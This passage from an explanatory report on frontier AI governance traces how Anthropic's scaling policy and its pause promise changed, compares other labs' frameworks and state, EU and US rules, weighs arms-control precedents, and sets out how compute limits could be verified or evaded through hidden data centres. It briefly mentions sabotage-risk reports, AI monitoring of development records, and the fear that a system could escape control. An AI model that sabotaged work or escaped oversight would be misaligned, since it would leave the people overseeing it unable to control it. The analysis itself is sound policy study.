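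### A pause with conditions or a substitute for one

People who worried about AI disagreed about these policies from the start. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended them in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023). He argued that a pause with no condition for restarting gives developers nothing to work towards, whereas a scaling policy sets that condition in advance. He also argued that companies could sign up while stopping still seemed far off, and that governments could later make the same rules binding on everyone.

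Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, but was unsure whether a pause by only some developers would do any good. At the time, he worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and he is married to Anthropic's president. He saw scaling policies as a compromise, because people who thought AI was already too dangerous and people who thought the danger was remote could both agree to stop if tests found specific dangerous capabilities.

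Simeon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, argued against these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established industries, engineers first set the highest acceptable probability for an accident of a given size, then show that their system stays below it. Anthropic's policy set no such limit and left the company to decide what phrases like "substantially increase the risk" meant. Campos also objected to the word "responsible" because it suggested to governments that scaling was acceptable by default. Other critics feared that ministers at the AI safety summit Britain was about to host would settle for voluntary policies and stop considering anything stricter.

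The policies meet the definition of a pause with an exit condition only once somebody declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Until then, they allow development to continue. Hubinger's argument therefore relied on companies making that declaration and keeping their promise to pause when doing so had become expensive.

### The escape clause

Anthropic later described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that the company would stop regardless of what its rivals did.

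The policy had always contained an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

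From October 2024, the promise was to pause unless a less careful rival had caught up, which was always likely in a close race.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
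| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with the exception | No general promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risk acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Assessment of overall risk | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
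| Future safety work | Higher levels left mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of goals, none of them binding |
| A rival with better safeguards | No duty to match them | A serious effort to match them if the cost is similar |

On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold, and the timing invites suspicion. However, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model beyond a certain capability, and it published one for Opus 4.6 although the threshold did not require it.

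Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, demand an outside review of any Risk Report. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and in July, version 3.4 redefined the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list on 2 December.

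### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it published version 3.0. First, tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the American research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

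The first of these reasons largely concedes Campos's complaint about vagueness.

A collective-action problem underlies all three. The danger to the public comes from every frontier developer, so one company's pause may not reduce it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

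Suppose three companies together create a 10% chance of disaster. If all three paused, the chance might fall to 2%. If only the most careful one paused, the other two would have less safety research to copy and less pressure to match its standards, and the chance might rise to 11%. But the careful company may also be making the others hurry. If so, its pause might reduce the chance to 8%, and it ought to pause even if the others don't.

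No one can measure which of these is closer to the truth. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and that some of them thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic's argument is also convenient for the company, since any company in a race can use it, including the leader.

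The company also made an argument that does not depend on what rivals would do. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers huge costs or a pause, staff have a reason to find that it has not. The public might then be better served by an honest report of high risk from a company that carries on anyway than by a reassuring report from a company that would otherwise have to stop. But the same reasoning would count against almost any safety rule with consequences. Regulators elsewhere deal with the problem by having outsiders do the testing.

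### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option to a commitment the company would not have honoured. They also value the Risk Reports, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before the public sees it and because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

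They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning, and might have pushed governments to act. Anthropic will not get the same reaction if it reports in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and then justifies carrying on. It also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, so for now it will be "grading its own homework". Other companies that had copied the policy could treat the change as permission to weaken theirs. If the problem was that no company can stop alone, they add, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for a federal law later that year answer much of this criticism.

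The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is partly fair, but the company never refused a pause that its policy required. It changed the policy first, as the policy allowed. Its defenders can also point to the escape clause, which had made the promise conditional all along.

But Anthropic's own account undermines that defence. Its current policy says the old one committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did, as the critics had understood. Anthropic also acknowledges there that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen". So the company dropped the promise before that situation arose, because it expected that keeping it would become harmful. Williams and Freund think the company also failed to correct people who believed the promise was firmer than it was, and some of those people now have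 less confidence in its new commitments.

### The research threshold of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's most demanding threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research.

A model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Even without such a model, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for ninefold progress overall. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which would be 81-fold.

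In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the confidential version of the report. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

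On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential to avoid helping competitors.

At this point the policy required Anthropic to carry out its own plans, but not to pause. Those plans include ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development that AI would search for suspicious behaviour, and tests of its models' tendencies. Anthropic also planned to become better at finding ways round its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved this in October, almost three months early, for its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations for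 the whole industry at the same threshold are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its model, and that its own chief executive could not misuse it.

The policy still contains two promises to delay. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and their safeguards are doubtful, which is roughly how Amodei describes the industry. Those are also the conditions in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

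Less than three weeks after the amendment, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the main aims were to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). Nolan adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The announcement surprised close readers of the prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded in October that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own.

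Anthropic never paused while its promise to pause was in force, but it did pause briefly after dropping the promise, so the promise was evidently not the only thing that could make the company wait. Under the old policy, though, outsiders would have known in advance what would start and end a pause, whereas now Anthropic decides both as it goes along.

### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and kept an explicit commitment to halt development. The framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For self-improving AI at Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI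 made an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must announce the change publicly and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptably low, and a company body must approve the case before the model is released. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company. But it presented its security levels as recommendations for the industry, and said they would protect society only if other developers adopted them.

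Google had made much the same argument about five months before Anthropic did. Google drew less criticism, presumably because it had never made as prominent a promise to stop. OpenAI's wording is now the firmest of the three, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether a model had reached the Critical threshold.

### Laws that require a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to build on these policies. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

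Nobody can use SB 53 to order a developer to stop. The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a promise to pause in the framework would have some legal force. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its promise under this law almost exactly as it did. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the commitments in its scaling policy may not be the ones California enforces. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

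New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its duties are similar, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The version legislators first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments removed that ban, so New York cannot order a company to stop either.

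### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

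That undertaking is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped seven months later, and it has no general exception for reckless competitors. Companies choose their own criteria for what is acceptable, as they do in their voluntary policies, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to question their conclusions. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. But it cannot halt the training in California of a model that the company never offers in Europe.

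### Washington's interventions and the Accord

The US has no federal law of this kind. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

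The Commerce Department can therefore order a company to stop offering a model, at least where export controls apply, but it has not shown that it can stop training. Companies also cannot tell in advance what would lead to such an order, because the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, The Information reported in November. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no outside authority to enforce it, but its thresholds, tests and exit condition were public, and the government has published no equivalents.

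The voluntary White House Accord of September now has deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Outside auditors could fix one of the main weaknesses of the scaling policies, which is that companies check their own work. But the Accord gives neither the auditors nor the government the power to order a pause. If an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company could keep training while it decided how to respond.

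## Which factors predicted the outcomes, and how frontier AI compares

The laws and company policies on frontier AI are too new for anyone to know which will last. Controls on weapons have a much longer record, and several scholars have studied it to learn when states keep to a restriction. Comparing the cases from landmines to autonomous weapons provides a rough check on their findings and helps show which AI proposals resemble controls that worked.

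### Scharre and Lamberth's survey of arms control

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) surveys attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the New START treaty. Its summary table has 44 entries, each with the type of rule, the motive and a verdict on whether it worked. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as a success only if it restrained what states did, so a treaty that everyone signed and then ignored is a failure.

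Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how desirable and how feasible each control was. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel wounds, kills civilians or threatens the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether they can see that others are following it, and how many states have to agree. They think military value matters most. For example, states gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are plainly more horrible.

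They also find that complete bans have worked better than rules about use. Three treaties in their table regulated how a weapon was used: the submarine rules, the 1980 mine protocol and the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. They rate the first two as failures and the third as a mixed success. They argue that in wartime an army that may attack some targets tends to move on to the forbidden ones, whereas both sides can recognise a limit like "no gas". Complicated rules have lasted mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two governments had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime.

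*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the 1996 mine protocol, arguing that regulation is more likely than a ban to win compliance from the United States, China and Russia. All three accepted the protocol, but it has done little to restrain Russia in Ukraine.

The main weakness of Scharre and Lamberth's survey is that its table doesn't score each weapon on value, clarity or ease of verification, so readers can see which controls worked but can't check whether the proposed factors explain why. The reasoning could also become circular, because it is easy to conclude that a weapon had little value once states have given it up. Scharre and Lamberth avoid this with gas, which they say would be useful even if it only forced enemy troops to fight in masks. Some of their verdicts have dated quickly. In 2022 they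 rated the limits on American and Russian long-range weapons a success and the mine ban generally successful, but the New START treaty has since expired and five states have left the mine ban.

### Watts on weapons that resist regulation

Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, looked for the explanation in the weapons themselves. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, went through the treaty history of 13 kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms, and picked out six traits:

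- **Effectiveness.** States seldom give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Armies may still use incendiary weapons against soldiers, partly because fire gets into bunkers.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing from balloons, but resisted them on submarines.
- **Deployment.** Weapons already in wide service resist bans, though states sometimes accept rules on their use.
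- **Medical compatibility.** Weapons that cause wounds army surgeons know how to treat are hard to restrict. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect were easy to ban.
- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states try to ban weapons that threaten their position, such as the crossbow and the submarine, and nearly always fail.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust makes regulation easier, and campaigners can build it up over time.

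Watts recognises that a weapon can be hard to ban and still be open to limits on its use, a distinction lost in a simple verdict of success or failure. But he gives no method for weighing traits that make a ban more likely against those that make it less likely, so his theory can fit almost any result. Poison, for example, is highly disruptive, yet states banned it long ago. Watts suggests this is because poison disrupts politics, through assassination, more than it disrupts battles. He concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon's traits.

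However, Watts (2016) applied the six traits in *Autonomous weapons* and concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a meaningful treaty in the immediate future. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, expected much the same after comparing autonomous weapons with landmines. They pointed to the lack of an agreed definition, the absence of casualties and the weapons' potential to be very useful. They noted that states had agreed to ban landmines before settling the definition, but thought autonomous weapons were too broad a category to be banned in the same way.

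No treaty has followed, so both forecasts were right. They are only slightly better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because most proposed treaties fail.

### Technologies that governments gave up without a treaty

Surveys of arms control mostly leave out weapons that governments decided against before anyone proposed a treaty. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects such cases: nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, a planned Soviet computer network and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By his count, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

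Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In his cases, restraint often resulted from cost, bureaucratic rivalry or political upheaval, and in a few from treaty commitments or worries about risk. In one case from the early 1990s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

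Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, but says many of them need much more analysis. The list's main weakness is that it contains only technologies that people delayed or dropped. To find out what causes restraint, a researcher would also have to look at similar technologies that went ahead. The motives for restraint are also uncertain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but the limited batteries of the time may explain it better.

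He does not claim that AI will be easy to restrain. Governments found it easier to drop a technology when it would take many years to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. Frontier AI earns money at every stage, and several companies develop it.

### The cases compared on six factors

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and some are open to argument. "Value" means military or economic value to the main owners when they had to decide. "No veto" means supporters could adopt a rule over the objections of a few states or researchers.

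| Case and outcome | Value | Clear definition | Easy to verify | Substitutes | Visible victims | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers: ban on use and transfer, 1995 | Low | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical weapons: ban on possession, 1993 | Low | Partly | With inspectors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landmines: ban, 1997 | Medium | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster munitions: ban, 2008 | Medium | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
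| Ozone-destroying chemicals: limits, then phase-out | High | Yes | Mostly | Few at first | No | Yes |
| Submarines: rules on use, 1930 and 1936 | High | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons: limits from 1963 | Very high | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons: 2017 ban without the owners | Very high | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gene splicing: pause, then guidelines | High | Yes | Partly | Few | No | Yes |
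| Autonomous weapons: no treaty | High | No | No | Few | Few | No |

**Value** to the owners or likely buyers best distinguishes the technologies that were banned from those that were only managed. The main owners of gas and the armies that might have bought blinding lasers accepted bans because they hardly needed these weapons. They kept submarines and nuclear weapons, and accepted only limits or rules on them. Ozone-destroying chemicals are an exception, since whole industries relied on them to keep food cold and circuit boards clean, though other chemicals could eventually do the same work. The 1987 ban on medium-range missiles is harder to explain, because both sides had spent heavily on the missiles and still destroyed them.

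The technologies with **substitutes** were mostly those of low value. The ozone case shows that substitutes can come after the rules, because the prospect of shrinking supplies can push companies to develop them.

**A forum without a veto** did not predict whether a technology would be banned or regulated. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers and chemical weapons in forums where any participant could block a decision. Forums without a veto did let supporters write bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons that the main owners disliked, but could not make those owners join. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not led any nuclear-armed state to scrap a warhead.

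**A clear definition** is a poor predictor of the type of rule countries adopt. Submarines are easy to recognise, but Britain could not persuade other countries to abolish them. Nearly every country has accepted the chemical weapons ban, even though it depends on what an owner intends to do with a chemical, which is much less clear. A vague definition can delay any agreement, as it did with autonomous weapons. But when experts agreed on a description of those weapons in September 2026, governments still could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

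**Ease of verification** did not predict the outcomes either. The bans on lasers, mines and cluster munitions have no routine inspections, while navies that could count one another's submarines refused to give them up. Verification seems to matter most when one party's cheating could endanger the others. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. Outside the nuclear field, there were only two major agreements with such requirements, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

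**Visible victims** helped campaigners get landmines and cluster munitions onto the agenda, but they did not reliably lead to bans. Submarines had drowned thousands of sailors and passengers before the 1921 conference, and the effects of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima were widely known. Television showed civilians burned by napalm, and states only restricted its use. Bans were also adopted without visible victims. Blinding lasers had none, and the victims of ozone loss were mostly future skin cancer cases in statistical forecasts.

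### Why the pattern is weak evidence

Even if each factor had only two ratings, six factors would give 64 combinations, but the table has ten rows. Most combinations have never occurred, so we cannot tell from the cases we have how the others would turn out.

The factors are also correlated. A weapon with good substitutes is less valuable, and an army that doesn't value a weapon will worry less about whether others are cheating. Gas was of little use and governments also had something better, so the record alone cannot show which of these led them to give it up.

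Knowing the outcome also affects the ratings. CFCs can seem in hindsight to have always been replaceable, but in 1986 most observers would have rated them as highly valuable and their substitutes as poor, and few would have predicted a phase-out within ten years. Similarly, a scholar rating gas in 1939 would not have rated its value as low, given what British experts then expected of it.

Campaigns that never reached a negotiation are missing from the table, and they could change the results considerably. Suppose that four out of five campaigns that ended in a treaty had visible victims, but so did 32 of 40 forgotten campaigns that achieved nothing. The share is 80% in both groups, so knowing that a campaign had visible victims would not help predict whether it succeeded. Watts mentions one such case, the flechette, a small metal dart that armies fire in large numbers. Several countries wanted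 to restrict flechettes in the 1970s, but states never adopted a specific rule against them.

### Definitions by computing power or by capability

A rule on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of computing. The strictest sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the two most permissive at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher.

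Any fixed limit becomes outdated as methods improve. If a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today and efficiency triples every year, the normal rate in an example from Anthropic's scaling policy, it would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> after four years. A treaty that had not lowered its limit by then would allow anyone to train the model it was meant to prevent.

A definition by capability does not have this problem, since a model that can design a biological weapon is dangerous however much computing went into it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and tests of existing models are often inconclusive, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Such a definition is also hard to word precisely, as the Sanders–Casar bill's loose definition of superintelligence shows.

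A third approach, which has some historical support, is to define a ban by the technology's purpose rather than by technical details that may change. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules on new weapons last longer when written this way, as the laser protocol is. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, so a ban on pursuing it would have an obvious target. But they might stop saying so once it was illegal, and officials would then need other evidence, such as how much computing power the companies use.

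### Checking chips and data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, say that enforcing a computing limit involves three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known data centres do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist.

New chips should be the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the building where it will run. At data centres they know about, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If none of these methods worked, the operator could switch off the power.

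Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A site with 1,000 of them needs the same sort of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

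Whether anyone can enforce a treaty therefore depends on the limit it sets. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s at a site just small enough to escape notice, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Limit on training | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 29 days | 10 months |
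| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 8 years | 79 years |

Breaking the highest limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. A hidden site could break the lowest limit within a week. The lowest limit would prevent more dangerous models, but only if inspectors could find sites that look like ordinary buildings.

These estimates assume that the owner makes no special effort to hide the site. If the owner did, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody could entirely rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, which might stop inspectors before any technical problem did.

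Some of the missing tools could come from export controls. The United States already wants to know where its restricted chips end up, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using that need to test methods for later treaties. On-site inspections are well established but intrusive. A newer method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, and reveals little else about the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to monitor every chip.

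A limit on computing would go out of date because researchers would still be free to improve their methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states might check a ban on some of that research, and acknowledges that such work could also guide evaders. Ideas are much harder to count than chips, and inspectors who read a company's research to check whether it is legal will learn its most valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that governments would often refuse such inspections.

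### Three AI proposals on the same factors

| Factor | Ban on superintelligence | General pause in frontier training | Conditional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given up | Potentially enormous, though nobody has it yet | High: better models, while existing ones stay in use | Lower, as long as safeguards keep up |
| Clear definition | No | Yes, if based on computing power, but it needs updating | Partly: each capability needs its own test |
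| Easy to verify | No | For large data centres | Only with access to models and staff |
| Substitutes | Partial: specialised or weaker AI | Partial: existing models | Not needed while development continues |
| Visible victims | None | Some harm from current models | Some harm from current models |
| Forum without a veto | None that could bind both the United States and China | None that could bind both | A single government can legislate |

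**A superintelligence ban** has one advantage, which is that nobody would have to give up a system they already use. The same was true for most armies when blinding lasers were banned. But companies and governments expect far more from superintelligence than any army expected from a blinding laser, and they are already spending accordingly. Substitutes exist for some purposes. A company that wants new medicines may do well with a system that only predicts how molecules behave. A government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no substitute, and it would also want strong proof that those rivals were not building superintelligence in secret.

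**A general pause** is easier to define and verify, because inspectors can look for large training runs. Companies would give up more, because their customers expect better models every few months. If researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, a pause also gets harder to police the longer it lasts. This is a reason to set an end date or lower the limit regularly, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with their limits.

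**Conditional scaling** requires developers to give up the least, which helps explain why twelve companies voluntarily adopted such frameworks. Judging by the historical pattern, it is the easiest of the three to agree on. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because satellite images can't show whether a model passed a safety test. Outsiders need access to the models and the people who build them, which is why Amodei's proposals begin with embedded evaluators. Developers can also drop their conditions, as navies dropped those in the submarine rules when they became burdensome. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause, before it ever had to do so.

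The small number of leading developers helps all three proposals. Scharre and Lamberth think agreements are easier when few parties have to join, and a handful of companies in two countries build most of the leading models. However, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023. More developers will also matter as dangerous models become cheaper to train, so an agreement may need many more signatories later than it would today.

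### PauseAI's precedents: lasers and CFCs

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that because treaties banned blinding lasers and CFCs, "we can also ban superhuman AI through a treaty". The two cases help campaigners in different ways.

The laser protocol shows that governments can agree to ban a weapon before it has any victims, and that a leading power can change its mind quickly, as the United States did in 1995. The comparison with AI fails partly because armies gave up almost nothing of value by agreeing, and partly because the protocol lets states develop and store the weapons, while a ban on superhuman AI would have to stop development. Many researchers fear that such a system could escape control before anyone decided to use it, so a ban on use alone would do little to help.

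CFCs are a better precedent. They were a profitable civilian product made by a small number of companies, and the case against them rested on scientific forecasts of harm. Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the treaty, and a similar rule could deny chips to countries outside an AI agreement. Cheating was less dangerous with CFCs, though, because an illegal factory in China did a little damage to the ozone layer each year and scientists had time to trace it. A hidden project that produced a superintelligence might do all its harm at once. Governments limited CFCs first and agreed to phase them out only once substitutes had begun to appear, which is a better precedent for a gradual AI slowdown than for an immediate ban.

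PauseAI has a second plan that needs no treaty. It argues that the whole AI industry would pause if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped work. The supply chain is as concentrated as PauseAI says, but developers could keep training models for years on the 20 million chips already in use. Scharre and Lamberth add that cutting a country off from chips can push it to build its own chip industry, so later controls would have to cover more suppliers.

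### Crootof's case against the laser precedent

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons used the laser comparison first. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, offered the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers as a model for banning killer robots. The law professor Rebecca Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the lasers and autonomous weapons had very little in common. She combined her research with Watts's to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. These include that the weapon is ineffective, that the same military aim can be achieved in other ways, that the ban is narrow, and that others can identify violations.

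Crootof found that only one of the twelve factors, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. Human Rights Watch had acknowledged that autonomous weapons might revolutionise war and argued that this made a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make one more likely, because armies want to keep a weapon that might revolutionise war.

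Eleven years later, Crootof's judgement has held up well. A second condition, commitment by states, has improved because many more states now want a treaty, but few of those with the most advanced programmes are among them. Crootof was too generous in calling the laser protocol's scope clear, since it depends on what a weapon's designers intended. If the ban has held despite that flaw, the most likely reason is at the top of her list, that armies had little use for the weapon.

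Crootof also thought states might regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, as they had done with nuclear weapons. So far, states have agreed to neither a ban nor regulation.

### Comparisons with nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons from them. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could cause a catastrophe, and rivalry between two great powers drives both. Several of the studies also compare AI chips to uranium, since both are physical, hard to produce and needed to build the dangerous technology.

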